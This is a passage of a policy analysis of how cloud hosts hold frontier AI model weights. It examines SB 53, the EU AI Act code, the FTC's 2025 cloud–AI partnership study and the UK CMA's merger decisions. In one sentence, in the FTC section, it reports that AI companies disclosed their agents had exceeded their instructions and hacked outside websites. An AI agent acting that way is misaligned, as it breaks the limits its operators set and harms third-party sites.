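OpenAI's equivalent policy, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It gives examples of suitable controls, such as restricted access and independent audits. It does not list which attackers OpenAI does and does not promise to stop, so Habryka's complaint would not apply to it. Microsoft would be hard to place in such a list because its licence entitles it to OpenAI's weights. Oracle and OpenAI's other hosts are more like Anthropic's hosts.

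Google mostly avoids the problem by running its Gemini models on its own chips in its own buildings, where the technicians are its employees and so are clearly insiders. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's. It recommends roughly SL2, which does not cover insiders, for models that could help with biological weapons, and reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google's limit is therefore similar to Anthropic's at a similar level of danger, but a dishonest Google executive who took Gemini's weights would be stealing from Google, not from a customer.

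When Google installs Gemini in customers' own data centres, someone else hosts its model weights, as is the case with Anthropic's. Google uses Nvidia hardware with confidential computing there, so it evidently does not want to rely on the customer's promise alone.

### California's SB 53 and the EU code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for its most powerful models. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties. This would cover a host's employees whether or not they count as "insiders".

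"Unreleased" could mean that the law covers only models not yet on the market. More likely it means weights the developer has not made public, which include Claude's, since Anthropic sells access to the model but keeps the weights secret. In either case the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan for protecting weights at its hosts and following it.

Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. But SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic now repeated Clinton's assurance about cloud deployments, it might have to show California's attorney general what the assurance meant.

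The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for their physical infrastructure, with no exception for infrastructure that belongs to somebody else. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives the details in its safety and security chapter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed. A signatory has to say which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders. The code also calls on developers to:

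- keep a register of every device and location where they store weights
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate
- limit physical access to the machines
- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach the weights

A developer may use other measures that achieve the same result. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so copies left at a former host remain the developer's responsibility. These requirements are hard to meet for a company that rents its computers, because it needs the host's agreement to inspect a data centre or vet the technicians. Karnofsky's argument is still compatible with the code, since a developer chooses its own security goal and might decide that theft by a host's executives is too unlikely to include.

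| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Generally those trained with more than 10^25 |
| Who has the duty | The developer | The developer |
| When it must report theft of weights | Within 15 days of discovery, if the theft leads to death or injury | Within 5 days of learning of a serious breach |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

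### Who answers if the host fails

The developer answers to the regulator in both places. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have duties under these rules for the models they develop themselves, but hosting Claude does not make them its developers. A fine for poor security at an Amazon data centre would therefore go to Anthropic, which could recover the money from Amazon only if their contract allowed it.

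Other laws apply to the host directly. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to manage risks to their own services and report serious incidents, which helps when an outsider breaks in. If a host deliberately copied the weights, the developer could sue for theft of trade secrets, and in the United States prosecutors could bring criminal charges. To win, the developer would have to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, so it needs confidentiality terms and technical controls even with a host it trusts.

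None of this works well if the host copies the weights secretly. The developer's deadline for reporting a theft starts only when the developer discovers it, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the host to report the theft of another company's model.

### What Anthropic told investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's stock-market filing cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that its own models could introduce security weaknesses into its systems, and that criminals already use AI to find vulnerabilities. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If somebody used stolen weights to cause one, Anthropic might have to pay much of the cost itself.

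The filing warns investors of the commercial risk that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may learn useful things about Anthropic's business. A host that studied Claude's weights would be an extreme case of this. The filing discloses the conflict of interest but does not commit Anthropic to any particular protection against it.

The filing's cover carries the usual notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, so investors have to rely on Anthropic and the courts. US securities law lets people who bought the shares sue Anthropic if the filing misstated or left out something important about security. It gives them no similar claim against Amazon if Amazon copied the weights, even though the theft could lower the value of their shares and help Amazon's own models.

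## How the US Federal Trade Commission examined the deals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law in the United States. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their partnership agreements and internal documents about them. A year later its staff published a report describing how a developer's knowledge reaches its host, mostly with the developer's agreement. The staff did not consider whether a host might take the weights without permission.

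### A study without a verdict

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law. The companies sent evidence until September 2024, and on 17 January 2025 the FTC released a report by its technology staff, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025). The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

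Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They could not have measured the effect on competition, because they questioned only the five companies and none of their rivals. The study was also not a merger review, in which the agency decides whether to try to block or undo a deal.

To protect trade secrets, FTC staff blacked out parts of the evidence and attributed many findings to "at least one" partnership. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether a finding concerns Microsoft, whose licence would probably permit the activity described, or Amazon or Google, which may have no such licence.

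### Spending commitments and parity clauses

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn, before anything promised for the last $4bn of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

These figures, from press reports and company announcements, are now far too low. Google alone has since raised its total to about $33 billion, by Lichtenberg's count. The terms have also become more lopsided. In 2023 Anthropic promised Amazon about one dollar of cloud spending for each dollar invested, compared with four in the April 2026 deal.

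One cloud company claimed publicly that separate teams decided on its investment and negotiated the cloud contract, but the internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the investment and the contract as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another saw little risk in building machines for its partner, because it could use them itself or rent them to somebody else if the partner ran out of money.

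Some agreements also gave the investor influence without votes. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of the developer's important decisions. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had used these rights to varying degrees.

Parity clauses have a more direct effect on custody. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold itself, and could not release a new model on its own service first. One provider also sought parity in features, prices, marketing and the commissions the developer paid its sales staff. A developer with such a clause has to put its newest weights on the partner's machines by launch day, even if it would rather test the security there first.

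### What reached the cloud companies

Employees carried much of the knowledge between companies. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to join the other's teams and spend most of their time there, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. An engineer who has worked on a model knows which experiments failed and why the developer chose one design over another. These exchanges also complicate the question of who counts as an insider, because a cloud company's engineer working inside a developer might have authorised access to the weights while being paid by a competitor.

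The FTC staff found that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, which the staff said included models, training methods and source code. Only one of the three partnerships involved OpenAI. The other two were Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, so at least one of those investors must have had such access. The access may have been only what Amazon or Google needs to sell Claude. But one provider's early list of possible collaborations included "pretraining algorithmic insights" (techniques for the main stage of training) and the use of its partner's models for research.

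At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. This is usually called distillation, and it can transfer some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. Confidential computing does not prevent it, because the provider can collect outputs by using the model.

The providers also received commercial information. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. A document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Knowing those needs is valuable to a company deciding where to build data centres and what chips to design.

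In another internal document, a respondent described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The document does not show that any company planned to do this. The respondent's name is blacked out, so it may have come from a worried developer or from a cloud company discussing its own position.

In other documents, one provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Another feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop the necessary technology, and it hoped to learn the "art" of refining such models from its partner. So at least some of the hosts entered these deals intending to become better competitors to the companies whose models they were hosting.

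### An informational advantage

In section 5.3, staff explain how this might harm competition. A cloud company gets information from its partner that other cloud companies and developers do not have. It could use that information to improve its own models or decide which products to build, giving it an advantage over rivals without such a partner. The developer may also suffer, since all three cloud companies sell models that may compete with its own.

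Part of the advantage comes from running a sales platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer other developers' models next to their own and can see which ones customers use, even when they have no stake in the developer. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in 2024.

Anthropic now depends much more on sales through these platforms, which rose from 11 percent of its revenue in 2023 to about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, Lichtenberg reports. The cloud companies also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms through these sales.

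The theory is plausible but incomplete. If Amazon learns from Anthropic how to build better models, customers may get a stronger alternative to Claude, and competition may increase at first. The harm would come later, if developers cut back on research because they expected their cloud hosts to use the results, or if cloud companies without a partner stopped competing. FTC staff did not claim to have shown either effect. They suggested checking what information cloud companies outside the partnerships already have, which would be a sensible first step.

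Theft differs from the competitive harm in the FTC's theory because it happens without the developer's consent. A host that has permission to study a model is not stealing it, but permission does not settle a competition case, because two companies can agree to something that harms everyone else. An investigator testing the FTC's theory would read contracts and measure markets. Investigating suspected theft or espionage would require access logs, network records and the machines themselves. Sabotage is even less related to section 5.3, since a host learns nothing by damaging its partner's model.

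FTC staff published nothing about how anyone protects model weights. They mentioned weights only to explain what it means for a developer to release them publicly. The closest they came to discussing custody of the weights was noting that cloud companies may learn about their AI customers by monitoring them, and the example they gave was usage figures. A footnote cites Anthropic's 2023 article *Frontier Model Security*, but only to support the point that models are valuable property.

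The FTC did not ask about security in its orders either. It asked for the agreements and management's analyses of the deal. It also asked about the reasons for the agreements, each company's influence over its partner, exclusivity, privileged access, and anything the companies had told other governments. Staff may still have read security terms, because the first request covered every agreement, attachment and side letter. If so, they redacted those terms or left them out.

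### The two dissents

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two of the FTC's five commissioners, voted to publish the study but objected to all of section 5, which contains the theory about information. Ferguson (2025) called it speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He noted that staff had excluded the effect on competition from the scope of their report, and advised readers to skip section 5 or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

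Ferguson warned against regulating AI in a hurry, but he also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers as a way to weaken a competitive threat.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared a fellow commissioner's concerns about section 5. She proposed that future work study a different question, whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict free speech. Neither commissioner mentioned the security of the weights.

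Ferguson was right that staff had not shown any harm to competition, but he criticized section 5.3 too harshly. The companies' own documents support every step of its argument except the effect on the market. They show that information reached the cloud companies and that at least one intended to use it in a competing model.

Three days after publication, President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC. Ferguson had already told people to ignore the part of the study about what hosts learn from developers.

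### What the FTC has done since

Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that the investigation was continuing under Ferguson.

The FTC's main public action on OpenAI and Anthropic concerns consumers. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating both companies, along with others, over dangers their technology may pose to the public. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that in the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that their agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. The investigation began earlier in the year, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

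The FTC then sent each of the two companies a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

This investigation could conceivably cover custody of model weights. A break-in at a host that exposed Claude's weights would be a security incident, and a false public promise about protecting them might count as deceiving customers. But the agency is looking for harm to consumers, and a secret copy of the weights in a competitor's laboratory might never cause any. The agency is also questioning the developers, and by late October it had not named any cloud company among the recipients of its demands, although it planned to send more.

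Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the 2024 study, told Axios in November 2026 that the investors' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

### Why the investors may not have to notify anyone

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, a US company planning a large acquisition normally has to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The basic reporting threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, a tiny fraction of what Amazon or Google has invested.

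For shares in a corporation, however, the Act covers only voting securities, meaning those that carry the right to vote for directors. Anthropic's Class N shares do not carry that right, so Google could buy another $10 billion of them in November 2026, apparently without having to notify either agency.

Convertible notes, such as Amazon's loans to Anthropic, get similar treatment. An investor can buy a note without notifying the agencies, even if it could later become voting stock. A large investor has to notify them before converting the note into voting stock, because that counts as an acquisition, but not before converting it into non-voting stock.

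Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through notes that convert into non-voting stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon could apparently convert all the notes it still holds without having to notify the antitrust agencies. The shares generally gain voting rights when sold, so a buyer of a large block from Amazon might have to notify the agencies, even if it had no access to Claude's weights.

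It is harder to tell whether Microsoft had to notify. Until October 2025 its interest was in a limited liability company, and an investor in such a company has to notify only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the company closes. In January 2025 the FTC staff knew of no public disclosure of the type of ownership Microsoft had. Notifications are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft made one.

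A licence can count as the purchase of an asset, but generally only if it is so exclusive that even the licensor loses the right to use the technology. OpenAI always kept that right. Hosting is even less like a purchase, because a company that stores a customer's file does not acquire it. However valuable the file is, storing it never triggers a merger notification on its own.

These exemptions also apply outside AI. In 2021 the FTC reported on 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies had made over about ten years without having to notify the agency. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not require notification because of other criteria or exemptions.

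### What section 7 could reach

A deal that is exempt from notification can still be unlawful, and the agencies can challenge it after it has closed. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits buying any part of another company's stock or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It makes no exception for non-voting shares, but it does exempt buyers who acquire stock solely as an investment and do not use it to reduce competition. Amazon and Google would have trouble relying on this exemption because they negotiated large commercial contracts alongside their investments.

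One precedent involves the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23 percent of General Motors and also sold it paint and fabrics. In 1957, about 40 years after du Pont bought the stake, the Supreme Court held that it violated section 7 because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares if it passed most of the votes to its own shareholders. In 1961 the Supreme Court rejected that solution and ordered du Pont to sell the shares. A supplier's stake in its customer can therefore be unlawful long after the purchase, and taking away the supplier's votes may not be enough to make it lawful.

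The du Pont precedent fits the FTC staff's concerns about lock-in better than it fits an investor's custody of model weights. Du Pont's competitors had lost a customer, but Anthropic now buys computing from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as Amazon. A similar case would therefore be harder to prove today than in 2024.

A case about an investor's access to information would have some support in the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, which list access to a competitor's sensitive information among the possible harms of a minority stake. But the FTC would have to show that the investor got the information through its stake, and Amazon's access to Claude's weights comes from its hosting contract. A section 7 case based only on custody of the weights would fail for a similar reason. Oracle, for example, has no known stake in OpenAI, so there is no acquisition to challenge.

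### Would an information barrier protect the weights?

On the day it published the study, the FTC also posted a staff article with questions for future work. One was how cloud companies share information between their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams. The usual antitrust remedy for this kind of problem is an information barrier, or firewall, an order that forbids one part of a company from passing certain information to another.

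The FTC has imposed conditions on suppliers that compete with their customers. In 2018 the defence company Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, which made rocket motors for rival missile makers. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that Northrop kept those rivals' confidential information behind a firewall and continued to supply them with motors on fair terms. The Defense Department was to appoint an official to monitor compliance.

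A similar order for Amazon might let its cloud staff store and run Claude, but forbid them from sharing the weights, usage records or technical details with the people who build Amazon's own models. It might also stop engineers from moving directly between the two groups. This would deal well with the informational advantage described in section 5.3, but its effect on the security of the weights would be uneven.

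| Event | Likely effect of an information barrier |
|---|---|
| Theft by one of the host's employees | Small: fewer people have access, but technicians still need it |
| Copying on the orders of the host's executives | Useful: the order becomes illegal, and more people have reason to refuse it |
| Break-in by a foreign state | Little or none |
| Government order to the host | None |
| Withdrawal of service | None, without a separate duty to keep supplying the developer |

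The barrier would help most in preventing a competing research team from privately studying the weights. Someone at Amazon would have to violate a federal agency's order to give the researchers the weights, and the researchers would know they were breaking it too. But if they were careful, an outside monitor who only read policies and interviewed managers would probably find nothing.

To also protect against theft, the order would need technical measures, such as keys the developer controls, logs the host cannot alter and data centre inspections. An antitrust agency could justify some of these as ways to enforce the barrier, but would have little reason to require defences against foreign spies.

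A barrier would also have drawbacks. Amazon's chip designers need to know how Claude runs to improve Trainium, and Amazon's own models benefit from the improved chips. A barrier strict enough to contain that information would damage the collaboration. An order barring Microsoft's researchers from OpenAI's weights would take away rights that Microsoft has paid for.

Other antitrust remedies could make the weights less safe. Ordering Amazon to sell its Anthropic shares would remove its financial reason to treat Anthropic well, and banning exclusive contracts would probably lead developers to store their weights with more hosts.

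## How the UK Competition and Markets Authority examined the deals

Under UK merger law, a supplier can have a form of control over a company without owning any voting shares. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could therefore examine deals that the companies may not have had to report in the US. Between May 2024 and March 2025, it decided five cases involving large technology companies and AI developers. It concluded that four were not mergers it could review, and it approved the fifth. The CMA treated hosting as a possible source of power over a developer, but did not discuss the host's ability to copy the developer's models.

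### The test

Companies don't have to tell the CMA about a merger in advance. CMA staff look for deals that may need investigating, and the CMA then works through three questions.

1. Control: have two businesses "ceased to be distinct"? This happens when one gains control of the other or moves to a higher level of control. The lowest level is material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy materially. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a controlling shareholding. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.
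2. Size: is the deal big enough in the UK? In 2024 it was if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million. It was also big enough if the deal gave the companies a combined share of at least 25 percent of some type of goods or services, or increased a share that was already that large.
3. Competition: has the deal substantially reduced competition in the UK, or might it?

If a deal meets the tests for both control and size, and the CMA acts in time, there is a "relevant merger situation" and the CMA can then examine the deal's effect on competition. It usually has four months from when the deal completes or when the main facts become public, whichever is later.

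"Policy" here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals. A host could copy all of a developer's models without influencing the developer's policy. Holding the weights therefore matters to the question of control only if the developer depends on the host so heavily that the host can influence its policy.

| Deal | Decision | Question that ended the case | Reason |
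|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Control | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Competition | A merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Size | Anthropic's UK turnover and the combined market share were too small; the CMA left material influence undecided |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Control | No material influence |
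| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Control | Material influence since 2019, but no increase to de facto control |

### Mistral and Inflection

Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1 percent of Mistral, a French developer. Mistral agreed to use Azure's computing and to sell its main models on Azure. Because the stake was so small, the case depended mostly on the contracts. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a computing contract can create material influence only if the developer depends on the supplier enough for the supplier to affect its commercial policy. An exclusive contract could have this effect, as could terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology. Mistral's contract was not exclusive and did not restrict its sales in this way. Azure supplied a fairly small part of Mistral's computing,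 and Mistral did not need Microsoft's consent for its decisions.

The law firm Weil saw the AI cases as a chance to examine how contracts, rather than minority shareholdings, can give a company material influence. On the CMA's reasoning, an AI developer's exclusive host could in principle have enough influence for a merger case without owning any of the developer's shares. UK merger law may therefore cover a company like Oracle, though US merger law does not. But OpenAI now has several hosts, so it would be hard to show that it depends on Oracle alone.

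In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people, each of whom chose to move, and that Inflection still owned its products. The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). A team and its know-how can legally count as a business if they allow an existing activity to continue, and Inflection's team continued its consumer AI work at Microsoft.

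The CMA measured size by UK visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5 percent of these visits. But the CMA also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which raised the combined share to between 60 and 70 percent. Pi was the tenth most visited of 14 chatbots and was not gaining on its competitors, several of which knew little about it. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

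In its Inflection decision, the CMA reasoned that AI products quickly go out of date, so the rights to an existing model soon lose value without a team to develop it further. On that reasoning, weights copied without the staff would probably be what UK law calls "bare assets", which are not a business. If a host secretly copied Claude, that would therefore probably not be a merger, but hiring most of Claude's developers might be.

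### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

By the time the CMA examined the partnership, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through loans convertible into non-voting shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists other possible sources of influence. AWS was Anthropic's main cloud provider, Amazon sold Anthropic's models through Bedrock, and Amazon had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had a right, redacted in the full decision, to hear first about any attempt to take control of Anthropic and to have time to make a counteroffer.

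Amazon also had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services. It told the CMA that its engineers would use the models through Bedrock. The published decision does not mention any right to inspect or change the weights.

The CMA did not decide whether this amounted to material influence. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no type of product or service in which the two companies had a combined share of 25 percent or more.

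The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) finds that Google, Alphabet's main business, did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no voting rights or board seat, and its consultation rights were the same as or similar to those of other investors. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors.

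Internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but the CMA found that it was mostly technical and concerned the computing and sales agreements. This is good evidence that Google was not setting Anthropic's strategy. It is less reassuring about the weights, because engineers can carry a lot of knowledge between partners.

The CMA would find the size question easier to answer today. The UK raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic has almost certainly passed that since. The UK also added a test for buyers with UK turnover above £350 million and at least a 33 percent share of some market. This test can apply even if the acquired company sells nothing similar, as long as that company has a link to the UK.

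The control question may now be harder in Amazon's case. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, a larger investment would not be a new merger unless it gave Amazon a higher level of control. The CMA may have been unable to review the deal while Anthropic was small, and may now be too late to do so. But the CMA found that Google had no material influence in 2024. If Google's much larger investment has since given it that influence, the CMA could treat the change as a new merger, provided it acted in time.

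### OpenAI: too early, then too late

The CMA had already missed its chance to review the deal that first gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft acquired material influence through its $1 billion investment in 2019. At the time, CMA staff did not think the deal needed an investigation, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent CMA staff a note about its $10 billion investment. They again took no action, reasoning that Microsoft probably already had material influence and that the new agreements did not change this.

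The CMA began to investigate ten months later, long after the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control, meaning the ability to determine OpenAI's policy.

The CMA launched its formal inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 4 March 2025 and made its decision the next day, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). It had gathered its evidence over the previous 15 months.

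Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had material influence over OpenAI, though OpenAI at first denied even that. In September 2024, OpenAI told the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs", which the published decision redacts. The following month, OpenAI argued that Microsoft had an incentive to use OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI may have been right, but it was also negotiating with Microsoft and could benefit from a regulator's attention.

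### Money, the board and November 2023

Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI. According to the CMA, its vetoes were mostly the kind that protect any large investor's money. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. In practice, Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest investor to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy, though the CMA redacted the main examples.

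The strongest reason to suspect that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. The non-profit's board dismissed him on 17 November, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered jobs to all of them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced.

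The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which barely communicated with the board directly. OpenAI's executives and staff put their own pressure on the directors. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft did not have the final say. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

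This is a reasonable answer to whether Microsoft determined the outcome. But the staff's threat was so effective partly because Microsoft could offer them jobs and the computers they needed to continue their work. A company that can do this has a great deal of power over a developer, even if it can't choose the developer's directors.

Later events weakened the case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft gained the right to a non-voting observer on the non-profit's board in December 2023 and lost it in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

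### Why computing mattered

The CMA considered hosting as part of OpenAI's need for computing. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years, and the 2023 agreement required OpenAI to buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft. The CMA records that OpenAI also had to host "all its models and services solely on Microsoft Azure". The contract therefore gave Microsoft custody of all OpenAI's models, as well as a licence to most of its technology.

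The CMA found that Microsoft's control of computing allowed it to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. Microsoft had taken an action, redacted in the decision, that made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. A developer that may run out of computing capacity has good reason to do what its only supplier wants, even if the supplier never threatens it.

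In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement. Microsoft got the first chance to supply any new computing capacity, but OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft did not provide it. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, with planned initial spending of $100 billion. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

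Microsoft's power over OpenAI's computing was strong evidence of de facto control, but once OpenAI could train models elsewhere, it could refuse Microsoft's wishes with less risk to its research. The CMA considered the remaining restrictions important and still found that Microsoft had "a high degree of influence" through computing. But it singled out OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft as a reason for concluding that Microsoft did not control the company. Training models elsewhere also gave more companies custody of OpenAI's weights.

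The CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025. It did not say what it would have decided in December 2023, when Microsoft was still the exclusive provider and OpenAI had just replaced most of its board. The evidence for control was stronger then. The CMA linked the new terms to OpenAI's demand for computing and did not suggest that the companies changed them to avoid a merger review.

### Technology rights and the final decision

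The CMA also considered whether Microsoft's exclusive licence and other contractual rights let Microsoft decide which companies OpenAI could work with. In early 2023 OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the software company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have had no objection in the end.

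Other decisions were harder to reconcile with Microsoft being in charge. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers. OpenAI later made ChatGPT work with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's equivalent. It also decided for itself which models to develop.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. This was probably correct, given the legal definition and the state of the partnership in 2025. OpenAI had found other investors and suppliers and was competing for Microsoft's customers, which a company under Microsoft's control would be unlikely to do.

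### A decision about jurisdiction

The CMA assessed the effect on competition only in the Inflection case. In the OpenAI decision, it warned that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. News reports nevertheless often described these outcomes as approvals, as in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) and ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*.

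When the CMA opened its case on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it was concerned that Microsoft might restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models, especially in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. It was also concerned that the partnership might weaken competition in the supply of AI computing, because OpenAI was such an important customer. The CMA did not raise the FTC staff's worry that a host might use what it learns from a developer to improve its own models.

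Foxglove, a British campaign group, criticised the CMA for taking more than a year over the case and then closing it weeks after the government appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in the UK, as the regulator's interim chair. The timing looked bad, but it is weak evidence of political influence because the same official, Joel Bamford, signed all five decisions, and the CMA had closed the Mistral, Amazon and Alphabet cases before Gurr arrived.

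The time limit is a better target for criticism. In 2019 OpenAI was too small to interest the CMA, and by the time it was important, the CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had acquired. A deadline usefully protects companies from having to undo old deals, but it works badly for deals with AI developers because they can grow from almost no sales to a leading position within a few years of accepting a cloud company's money.

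### Weights and the blacked-out passages

None of the five published decisions mentions model weights or examines how a host protects them. The Inflection decision lists security among the qualities that matter in a chatbot, but this does not refer to custody of the weights.

The blacked-out passages may contain something relevant. The OpenAI decision hides:

- what OpenAI had to disclose to Microsoft
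- a restriction on OpenAI that follows the requirement to host everything on Azure
- something that neither company may do with OpenAI's models, which could be to release them publicly

The CMA also blacked out the list of technology that Microsoft licensed from Inflection, which may have included the weights of Inflection's models.

The CMA probably did not assess the security of the weights in any of these cases. The structure of its reasoning is visible despite the gaps, and the CMA examined money, votes, computing, sales and technology rights as sources of influence. The only way it considered that a host could harm a developer was by withdrawing or restricting computing, which it treated as a source of bargaining power. It did not ask whether an employee, a foreign state or the host's own executives could copy a model.

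The CMA's job is to protect competition. The UK government has separate powers over national security under the National Security and Investment Act.

### The European Commission and Germany

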